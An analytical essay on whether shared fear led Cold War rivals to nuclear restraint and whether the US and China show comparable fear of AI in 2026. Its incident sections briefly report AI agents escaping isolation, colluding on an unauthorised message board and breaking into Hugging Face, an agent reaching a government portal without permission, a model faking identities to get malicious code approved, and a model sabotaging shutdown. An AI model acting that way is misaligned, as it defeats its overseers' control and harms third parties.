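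Kang, reviewing Cohen's 2017 book *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, explains how Cohen tests this theory against two others. If leaders had learned from earlier nuclear powers, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's ideas imply, they would have been cautious from the start, but they were not. If they had only been testing an opponent's resolve, they would have stopped once the opponent made some sacrifice to show it, but they persisted. Kang objects that very few countries have had nuclear weapons, and that Cohen does not explain how an opponent's actions come to frighten a leader.

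Fear is also hard to measure. Part of Cohen's evidence for Musharraf's fear is that Pakistani newspapers covered the crisis of May 2002 about eight times as heavily as the attack on India's parliament the previous December. This is evidence of national alarm more than of Musharraf's own fear. The United States was also pressing him to restrain the militants, and Cohen admits that the effects of fear and American pressure are hard to separate, though he doubts that the pressure achieved much. The lesson may not have lasted. India and Pakistan carried out air strikes on each other in 2019 and fought again in May 2025, under leaders who had not been in charge in 2002.

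Even if Cohen is right, he explains restraint in foreign policy, not restraint in arms. Khrushchev became more careful about using nuclear threats, but the Soviet buildup continued. The officials who said "Remember Cuba?" may illustrate Cohen's point about control, because they could expect more missiles to give them more control in the next crisis.

### Experience across many disputes

Cohen relies partly on Horowitz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009) for evidence that his own cases fit a general trend. Horowitz used several statistical models to examine whether the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects its military disputes. He looked at reciprocation, where the target of a military challenge responds with a military move of its own. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges, and their opponents were more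 likely to reciprocate theirs. The effect reversed over time.

If leaders learn caution, we would expect this pattern. But Horowitz measures years of possession rather than fear, and over those years arsenals can also grow, borders can settle and governments can set up ways to communicate. Very few states have had nuclear weapons for decades, so the results for long experience must come from a small group that includes the United States and the Soviet Union.

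Statistical results in this field can also vary greatly with the method. Earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* finds no significant reduction using methods it describes as more appropriate. This is a reason to treat any single estimate with caution, though it does not refute Horowitz, who asked about experience.

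Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think results have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in such conflicts. If they are right, nuclear weapons may change the form of a rivalry more than its intensity, much as SALT I did.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because both then have more reason to avoid starting a conflict. But a state whose missiles are vulnerable to a first strike has good reason to build more of them. The conditions that make leaders careful in a crisis may therefore make them less willing to accept limits on their weapons, which fits Soviet behaviour after the Cuban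 missile crisis.

### Experts and a common vocabulary

Leaders who fear nuclear war still have to decide what would make it less likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences small, although building more seems the obvious response to that fear. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) tries to explain how they came to see the limits as safer.

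He credits an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with recognised knowledge who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders depended on theories from a group of American scientists and strategists about how one might begin. They argued that part of the danger came from the forces themselves, if these gave either side a reason to strike first, and that two enemies could reduce the danger together without settling their other quarrels.

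Adler describes what followed as a kind of evolution, in which the experts produced ideas, the American government selected some as the basis for negotiation, and those ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty put them into practice. The two governments could now discuss which weapons made a crisis more dangerous, as well as which side had more weapons.

The same knowledge could support opposite policies. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the group, was staff director of the Gaither study, whose 1957 report helped spread alarm about American vulnerability. The work convinced him that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war, however much the country spent on defences, and he became interested in disarmament. Experts had disagreed from the start. In 1946 William Borden predicted that countries would use nuclear weapons against military targets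 and that such wars could be won, while Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars.

Experts disagreed, so their knowledge alone cannot explain what the government did. Adler calls the choice among them political. Maurer's account of Laird suggests that Congress's reluctance to pay for missile defences had a large influence on that choice in 1969.

It is also harder to show that Soviet leaders were persuaded, because they had a simpler reason to want the ABM Treaty: it would hold back American technology. The clearest evidence that people in Moscow had accepted the ideas came later, when Velikhov's circle advised against copying SDI and Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on it. Adler's account explains the terms of the treaty more convincingly than the decision to seek one. It also explains why fear could lead Reagan to propose missile defenses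 in 1983, since he rejected the idea that safety required leaving the population exposed to attack.

### What counts as success

The number of successes in the table depends on what counts as success. Five cases ended in some kind of agreement on nuclear forces. The number falls to three if safety measures are excluded and to one if only reductions count, and none of the cases led to abolition.

A similar choice lies behind the dispute over Sears's cases. Sears counted four as full or partial successes, but two of them, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, are failures by Uchaev and Kvartalnov's standard. That leaves the ban on biological weapons and the ozone hole, or only the ozone hole if Belfield's doubts about the ban are right.

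Uchaev and Kvartalnov are so strict because calling a weapon an existential threat means saying that humanity's time may run out, while sovereign states plan as if they will last indefinitely. Governments therefore "eternalize" the weapons, treating them as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this habit in the 1940s debates over atomic energy and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. In an earlier article (2023), they argued that it hides how serious the nuclear danger is and makes war more likely. From this point of view, the ABM Treaty was a failure because it made the weapons easier to live with, even though both sides kept it for decades.

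*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that criticises calls for an American race to advanced AI, relies on Sears's finding that treating a problem as one of national security often makes it worse. Testing that finding requires comparing failures with successes, so the standard for counting a success matters. If the response to the ozone hole is the only success, there is too little evidence to say much about what produces success.

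The looser standard is more useful for asking whether a common danger makes rivals race. A cap on launchers is some evidence against the broad backfire claim, even if thousands of warheads remain. The stricter standard is better for judging whether humanity is safe from nuclear war, and Lewis-Jones uses something like it to conclude that states have failed to secure humanity's survival.

### Few cases, and no nuclear war among them

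With so few cases, small changes in judgement matter a great deal. Eleven rows ended in agreement or buildup, and the five with a low or modest cost were the only ones that ended in agreement. Assigning those five labels at random would produce this perfect match once in 462 attempts. But two of the cost labels are debatable. If the missile cuts of 1987 and 1991 were labelled costly and the SALT II limits modest, chance would produce a match at least as good as the new one about once in 15 attempts. The rows are also not independent, because three of them come from the Cuban crisis.

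Hindsight makes the problem worse because anyone judging how much a limit required governments to give up already knows whether they accepted it, and it is easy to assume that they gave up little if they did. Opinions recorded before the decision, such as the Joint Chiefs' warning in April 1963 that the United States needed nuclear tests in all environments, are a better guide. Historians also tend to study the scares that people remember, and a scare is more memorable if a treaty followed it. A fuller list would include the Berlin crisis of 1961, during which the United States and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

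Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. A crisis that ended in nuclear war would have left no treaty, and might have left few historians to study it. Suppose 100 crises frighten leaders on both sides. In 60 of them, fear makes the leaders cautious and no war follows. In the other 40, it makes them strike early or refuse to back down, and 30 of these end in nuclear war. Fear has led to caution in 60 percent of the crises, but a historian who can study only the 70 without nuclear war will put the figure at 86 percent.

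The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the two countries would still have had about a two in three chance of avoiding it from 1949 to 1991. At 3 percent, the chance would have been better than one in four. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* makes the related point that deterrence may be unlikely to fail soon and yet certain to fail if states rely on it forever.

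Some of what prevented war in 1962 had little to do with the leaders' fear. Kennedy did not know that the submarine B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, so his caution could not have stopped its captain from firing. If the captain had fired, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have feared war just as much and still failed to prevent it.

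## How far the United States and China see a common danger in AI

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow adopted safety measures fairly easily when both feared an accidental war and each knew the other did. The United States and China have exchanged promises about AI since 2024. Officials in both countries name some of the same dangers, but they also talk a great deal about winning. In September 2026, each government dismissed warnings about AI as a trick that would help the other.

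### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the American record of their meeting. The security scholar Erica Lonergan quotes the record in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Neither government had announced a plan to let a machine make that decision, so the agreement required little of them. It also did not cover software used to sort warnings and advise the person who decides. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has since seen signs that both countries are putting more AI into nuclear-related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

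The next agreement came out of trade diplomacy. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussions within consultations on "economic and trade issues." Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

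| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text keeps the ordinary term, but this may be only a difference in vocabulary. A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained what would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain.

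On 11 November Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. He added that the governments planned to share methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second version is far broader because it would cover a drone choosing a target as well as the start of a campaign.

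The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on super intelligence, which he listed with farm products and energy. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

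### The dangers each side names

Officials in both countries have spoken of misuse, accidental escalation and loss of control, but they do not always mean the same thing.

Xi said in September that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI." His foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the leaders had agreed to this, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The corresponding American passage mentions only risks and benefits. Bessent also worries about misuse, which might have united the two governments, but he presented it as a reason to compete. In November he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

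The two countries' views are closest on accidental escalation. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation," and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the concern at a United Nations meeting in June 2026. Bessent said one purpose of the new dialogue was to reduce misunderstandings. The 2024 promise is consistent with the same concern.

The United States and China are furthest apart on loss of control. Xi has said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control, but his meaning is unclear. Lonergan observes that Beijing considers AI's risks to the ruling party as well as to international security, so he may partly mean control by the party. In September, Trump called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "sick conspiracy," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The closest his administration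 has come to Xi's position is Bessent's statement that AI should not act alone in major military operations.

Both governments speak much more plainly about wanting to lead in AI than about a common danger. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins." In its latest five-year plan, the Chinese government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development." Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China argues that safety must not become a pretext for such barriers.

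The rivalry also affects how each side interprets warnings about AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI and said that this would require cooperation with China. Trump thought such warnings were meant to help China catch up. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to protect the American lead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators had already interpreted Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it was afraid of falling behind.

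Such suspicion makes it hard for the two governments to see a common danger. A government that is truly worried about AI may still fail to convince its rival, because the rival can explain away anything it says. Both governments toned down their language before the summit, but Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules for AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

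### Whether any incident has worked as a warning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot."

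The clearest government response came in the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing followed about two months after the break-in and would suit an accident of this kind, but little else connects the two. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning talks on AI, so preparations had begun before METR published its findings. The AI passages in the September texts do not mention Hugging Face or any other incident, and Bessent justified the channel by citing the general need for transparency between the two leading AI powers.

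Other events may have had as much effect. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and used them to try to get malicious code approved. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* gives most weight to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." He resigned weeks before the summit, and the heads of several AI companies then called for regulation. But leaders can respond to public alarm with an announcement without changing what they believe.

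The break-in was also a poor test of relations between the two countries because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. The Chinese government did not have to decide whether the United States had attacked China. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced that kind of question when an American spy plane strayed over Siberia during the Cuban missile crisis.

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, drew his lesson from a different event, the American and Israeli war with Iran. Shortly before the September summit, he wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in that war. If the war convinced him that American AI works, he has a reason to want more AI for China. So far no incident seems to have frightened both governments in the same way, and none has led either to accept a limit on AI that it had previously refused.

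### Lonergan's assessment and the experts' proposals

Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between the two, and nobody would verify or enforce them.

On that reading, the measures are weak evidence against the backfire claim, because two governments can set up an alert channel and still race, as the superpowers did in the 1970s. But they do count against the idea that rivals who treat AI as a national security matter cannot cooperate on it at all.

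Some experts want the two governments to go further. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in September 2026. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and whose work helps inform official talks. Their proposals include:

- Only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson).
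- AI could never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and there would be protections for energy, finance and health care (Jiang).
- The two countries would agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the same words for different amounts of automation (Jiang).
- The two militaries would have a dedicated hotline for AI incidents (Jiang).

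The last proposal addresses a danger that begins when one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate, perhaps also automatically, before anyone has worked out what happened. Leaders may have only minutes to stop the exchange, and a message that the first action was an accident could help them do so.

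Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a message sent over a new hotline would arrive in time, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military hotline when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A new hotline would have the same problem unless Beijing allowed lower-ranking officers to use it.

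The recipient would also have to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose also that China would call it an accident 90 percent of the time if it was one, and 60 percent of the time if it was an attack. A message then lowers Washington's estimate only to 22 percent. If the message had to come with technical records, and an attacker could produce convincing fakes only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to about 5 percent. But records detailed enough to convince Washington might also reveal how to get into Chinese systems, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections.

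Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. China handles AI in its foreign ministry's arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while the United States has spread responsibility across several agencies. This gives Chinese diplomats more practice in discussing AI as an arms control problem, but it does not show that they want limits more than American diplomats do.

### The charge of bad faith

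Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think Beijing wants limits on AI because it "intends to cheat." Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, they argue that courts and companies would make the United States obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese developers broke it. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would also gain from anything that slowed the United States. They think verification is nearly impossible and recommend denying China chips, manufacturing tools and access to American models.

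They support the charge with past conduct, including Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet record on arms control and China's behaviour in trade. They also cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI model, Claude, to spy on about thirty organisations. These are fair reasons for caution, but they are not direct evidence of what Chinese leaders intend to do with an AI agreement, and the spying broke no promise to the United States about AI.

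The argument that China wants limits because it is behind is also weaker than it seems. If China meant to obey a freeze on AI, it would be accepting second place, as the Soviet Union would have done under the missile freeze proposed in 1964. Limits favour the side that is behind if it plans to cheat, or if the terms let it catch up while holding back the leader. The United States could reject such terms and still negotiate.

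The charge hardly applies to what the two countries have agreed so far. The September measures set no limits, so the main way to cheat would be to stay silent about an incident. Either country could well do that, as was also possible under the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, but its silence would leave the other no worse off than before the channel existed.

Dodge and Hochberg also worry about AI. They describe tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, and conclude that controlling the spread of the most advanced systems is "incredibly important." Yet they want the United States to go "as quickly as possible." They fear both AI and China, but their remedy mainly addresses China, just as the remedy in NSC-68 mainly addressed the Soviet Union in 1950.

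### Telling fear from courtesy

Friendly statements about AI may have motives other than fear. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's language about "strategic stability" in May as an attempt to extend a truce in the trade war and gain time. If his statements about AI serve the same purpose, they should become rarer once the trade disputes are settled or the truce collapses, whereas fear of AI would give him reason to keep making them in either case.

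Costly actions would be better evidence than statements. Several could happen within the next few years:

- One government reports a serious failure of its own AI before journalists or foreign spies discover it. A first alert about something already in the news would mean much less.
- One government delays or restricts its own companies or armed forces because of a danger to both countries, even though doing so helps its rival. American chip controls do not qualify, because they restrict the rival.
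- Xi lets officials answer the incident line before the leadership has agreed on a position. This would give up some of the central control that the Chinese system values.
- The channel keeps working during a confrontation, for example over Taiwan, as the American and Soviet naval reviews did after the invasion of Afghanistan.

Private records would be even better evidence, especially the notes of Bessent's talks with He Lifeng, the briefings that Trump and Xi received before their meetings, and any orders to their armed forces about human control. Officials who discuss loss of control among themselves probably believe it is a real danger. If the briefings treat AI safety mainly as something to offer in exchange for chips or tariffs, the September agreement was closer to a courtesy than a sign of shared fear.

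## How AI danger differs from nuclear danger

The US and Chinese governments name some of the same dangers from AI, but neither has given up much because of them. It may still be early, and the two governments may yet face a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Or rivals may find it harder to develop a shared fear of AI than of nuclear war.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison usually list differences: AI is software, it has countless civilian uses, companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. It provides concepts such as deterrence and the security dilemma, and it shows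 the risks of plans that would lock in one country's lead. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because American officials once seriously proposed international control of all dangerous atomic work.

This finding partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. She included only those that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so their writers presumably thought the comparison worthwhile. Using the comparison to make predictions also requires the two dangers to be more alike than the uses she describes do. Anyone who expects fear of AI to restrain Washington and Beijing because fear of nuclear war restrained Washington and Moscow assumes that the two dangers share whatever made restraint possible.

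Hatz searched only for works in English. In a Chinese-language article in a Peking University journal, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University call the nuclear comparison a trap. They argue that it turns AI into a security issue, encourages secrecy and makes the contest between the United States and China look like one that each must win. Countries that are behind in AI may also remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty shut out states that had not yet tested a bomb, and hurry to develop AI before similar rules arrive. They add that American hawks invoke the Cold War to win support for a harder line on China. They prefer comparisons with electricity, the internet or food safety.

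This is a version of the backfire claim, but Su and Jia offer little evidence that the comparison has changed policy. They cite a January 2025 American plan to deny advanced chips and models to China and several other countries, and they think the plan has an obvious Cold War character. The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. The department said the plan would have stifled American innovation.

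### A danger that nobody has seen

By October 1962 American bombs had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Su and Jia point out that events such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments to control nuclear risks, and that AI had not had a comparable crisis when they wrote. The incidents of 2026 came later, but none came close to that scale.

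The demonstration of nuclear danger was only partial, though, because nobody had seen a war between two nuclear-armed states, which is what Kennedy and Khrushchev feared. Seeing the bomb's effects also did not produce agreement. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own bomb project, and the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half. Several of the works in Hatz's review nonetheless contrast today's disagreement about AI with a united response to Hiroshima. Hiroshima did help make extreme proposals respectable for a few years.

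Warnings about a danger that has not been demonstrated have a poor record. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, judges that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The lack of a demonstration therefore makes it harder for AI danger to feel close, but a single serious accident could quickly change that.

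### What the experts agree on

Physicists could calculate what a bomb of a given size would do to a city, but AI researchers disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely at all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites surveys in which substantial minorities of AI researchers, but not majorities, see a meaningful chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Su and Jia describe nuclear risk as a problem of "information asymmetry", in which a regulator knows what the danger is but not where it is. They describe AI risk as a problem of "common ignorance", because no one can foresee what form the harm will take or where it will appear. The nuclear powers could compete in weapons and still cooperate against their spread because both knew what they wanted to prevent, whereas rivals in AI have not agreed on what to prevent.

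Physicists agreed about the explosion itself, but not about much beyond it. Starting in 1946, experts argued about whether anyone could win a nuclear war, and they still argue about how much smoke one would produce. Governments reached arms control agreements despite these disputes. With AI, uncertainty might even help, since a government that cannot tell which country an accident would hit has some reason to want protection against one.

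The lack of a shared theory may be a bigger obstacle to AI restraint than the lack of a shared forecast. American and Soviet negotiators could draw on ideas about which weapons made a first strike tempting. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, nothing else in strategic studies quite rivals nuclear deterrence theory on matters such as mutual vulnerability and escalation. Without a similar theory for AI, two governments that both feared it could still disagree about what would make them safer.

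### What restraint would cost

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them, in large part because of its economic value. Slowing AI development might make a country poorer, while scrapping missiles would not. Companies would still pursue AI for profit even if governments ended their military competition, and armed forces would still want better systems even if companies agreed to slow down. Leading in AI also brings prestige, whereas chemical and biological weapons carry a taboo. Dasdan acknowledges that these ratings are his own judgements.

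Narrow agreements to limit AI give up fewer of its benefits. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, for example, does not hold back medical research. Hatz reports that proposals for limiting military AI often focus on specific capabilities that both sides would like to restrict and could check. The loss of benefits is a much stronger objection to pausing development of the most advanced general-purpose systems, because the systems that might escape control are also the ones that promise the largest gains.

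### Companies between the governments

A few states hold nuclear arsenals, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command. Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that most AI risk does not fit that description. His example is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. Chinese models rose from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A hotline between two capitals is less useful if neither knows what distant users are doing with the technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that trained models are software, which companies have a commercial interest in spreading.

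The historian Niall Ferguson describes two AI races, one between the superpowers and one among about five companies, which he compares to the Mafia families in *The Godfather* (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A president who feared AI would have to restrain both races.

Industry also put pressure on governments during the Cold War. The Soviet defence industry, for example, used SDI to win money for its own projects. But AI companies depend less on government orders than missile factories did, because they have many other customers. Governments still have some power over them as regulators and buyers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for military AI. They think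 companies would join to earn higher prices from governments, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance.

The spread of AI could lead rivals to cooperate. The superpowers began working together against the spread of nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, while they were still in an arms race. Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to work together in the same way against the spread of models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main threat from advanced AI is that individuals and small groups could make biological or chemical weapons, which both governments have reason to fear. But Beijing might have to restrain Chinese companies just as they are winning users abroad.

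### The hope of winning

In the 1980s Reagan and Gorbachev both said that nobody would win a nuclear war. Neither government says the same about the AI race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, observes that a great power whose rival seems close to superintelligence may fear being subjugated by that rival, or may fear the superintelligence itself. Only the second fear gives the two powers much in common.

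Dasdan gives three reasons why even a likely winner should prefer restraint. An AI that escaped control would harm its maker too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and a lead may not last because others can copy, steal or rediscover the technology. He concedes that the argument works only if disaster is likely and severe enough to outweigh the benefits of winning, and if leaders take it into account.

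An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision to race depends on each side's opinion of its chances of winning. Suppose each side values winning at 100, losing at −100, and both sides holding back at 0. Racing also brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster that each side values at −L.

- If each side thinks its chances are even, the expected prize is zero, so any fear of disaster makes mutual restraint better than racing.
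- If both agree that one side has a 70 percent chance, the leader expects 40 − 0.1L from racing and the other side expects −40 − 0.1L. A deal is possible at any positive L, because the weaker side would give up as much as 40 + 0.1L in trade or other concessions to avoid the race, and the leader would accept 40 − 0.1L.
- If each side thinks that it has a 70 percent chance itself, both want compensation. No deal can satisfy them until L exceeds 400, which makes the disaster four times as bad as losing the race.

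In this example overconfidence is a greater obstacle than inequality.

Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. In his view, even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a government might attack first if it wrongly believes its rival will gain such power. He advises Washington not to oversell AI's military potential, but notes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to oversell it.

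The contrast with the Cold War is also smaller than it looks, because in the early 1980s some American officials were still discussing how to fight and survive a long nuclear war.

### Checking compliance

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, which makes cheating easy. It is also used so widely across the economy and the armed forces that inspectors could discover algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. The trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets is therefore unusually severe.

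The negotiators of SALT I got around a similar problem by limiting silos, which satellites could see. Limiting advanced chips might work the same way for AI. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, after studying nuclear verification, thought verifying AI agreements might become about as manageable if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. But Girish Sastry and colleagues, whom she also cites, point out that chips give off no radiation to detect. They add that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who obtains a copy does not have to repeat the training.

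*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Training the most advanced models seems to meet the last two conditions for now, but running a copied model may not. A limit on very large training runs could therefore resemble SALT I's limit on silos. A limit on what people do with existing models would be closer to the biological weapons ban, which has no verification system.

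Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware or digital markers. Under the INF Treaty, a detector served a similar purpose by distinguishing SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. It worked because the two missiles already differed physically, whereas a hospital and an army can use the same AI model.

### Technology that outpaces treaties

A treaty based on one AI model's abilities could be out of date before anyone signed it. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and START took about nine, while Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimated others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months.

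Weapons also kept changing during the Cold War, and multiple warheads soon weakened SALT I. Negotiators settled simpler measures much faster, including the naval rules and the final text of the test ban. An agreement can establish a procedure instead of a numerical limit, as the naval agreement did with its annual review. AI's rapid development is a good reason to begin with alerts and regular consultation, but these would not limit the technology itself.

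The speed of AI development may affect shared fear as well as negotiation. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work) is especially dangerous because governments may misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race could give them a common understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage objects that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's hope also depends on openness, which governments in a race have reasons to avoid.

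### Does agreement require parity?

In a 2025 report that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from collective restraint.

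Ferguson agrees that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces. But he thinks China needs to negotiate now "precisely because it is behind." He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and argues that China is exposed to a pre-emptive American attack, possibly a cyberattack. He also thinks the current administration is far less restrained than Truman's.

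Ferguson's comparison weakens his argument. Stalin was much further behind in those years, and he responded by rejecting the Baruch Plan and building a bomb. A country that is behind has reason to want limits on the leader, but also to race or to act before the gap widens. Ferguson himself fears that China might take control of the Taiwanese factories that make the most advanced chips.

He gives a better explanation of why China might want an agreement than of why the United States would offer one. He argues that American finances cannot support an unlimited arms race and that the war with Iran exposed the limits of American power. The administration does not seem to agree, since its stated strategy in March 2026 was "to achieve global AI dominance."

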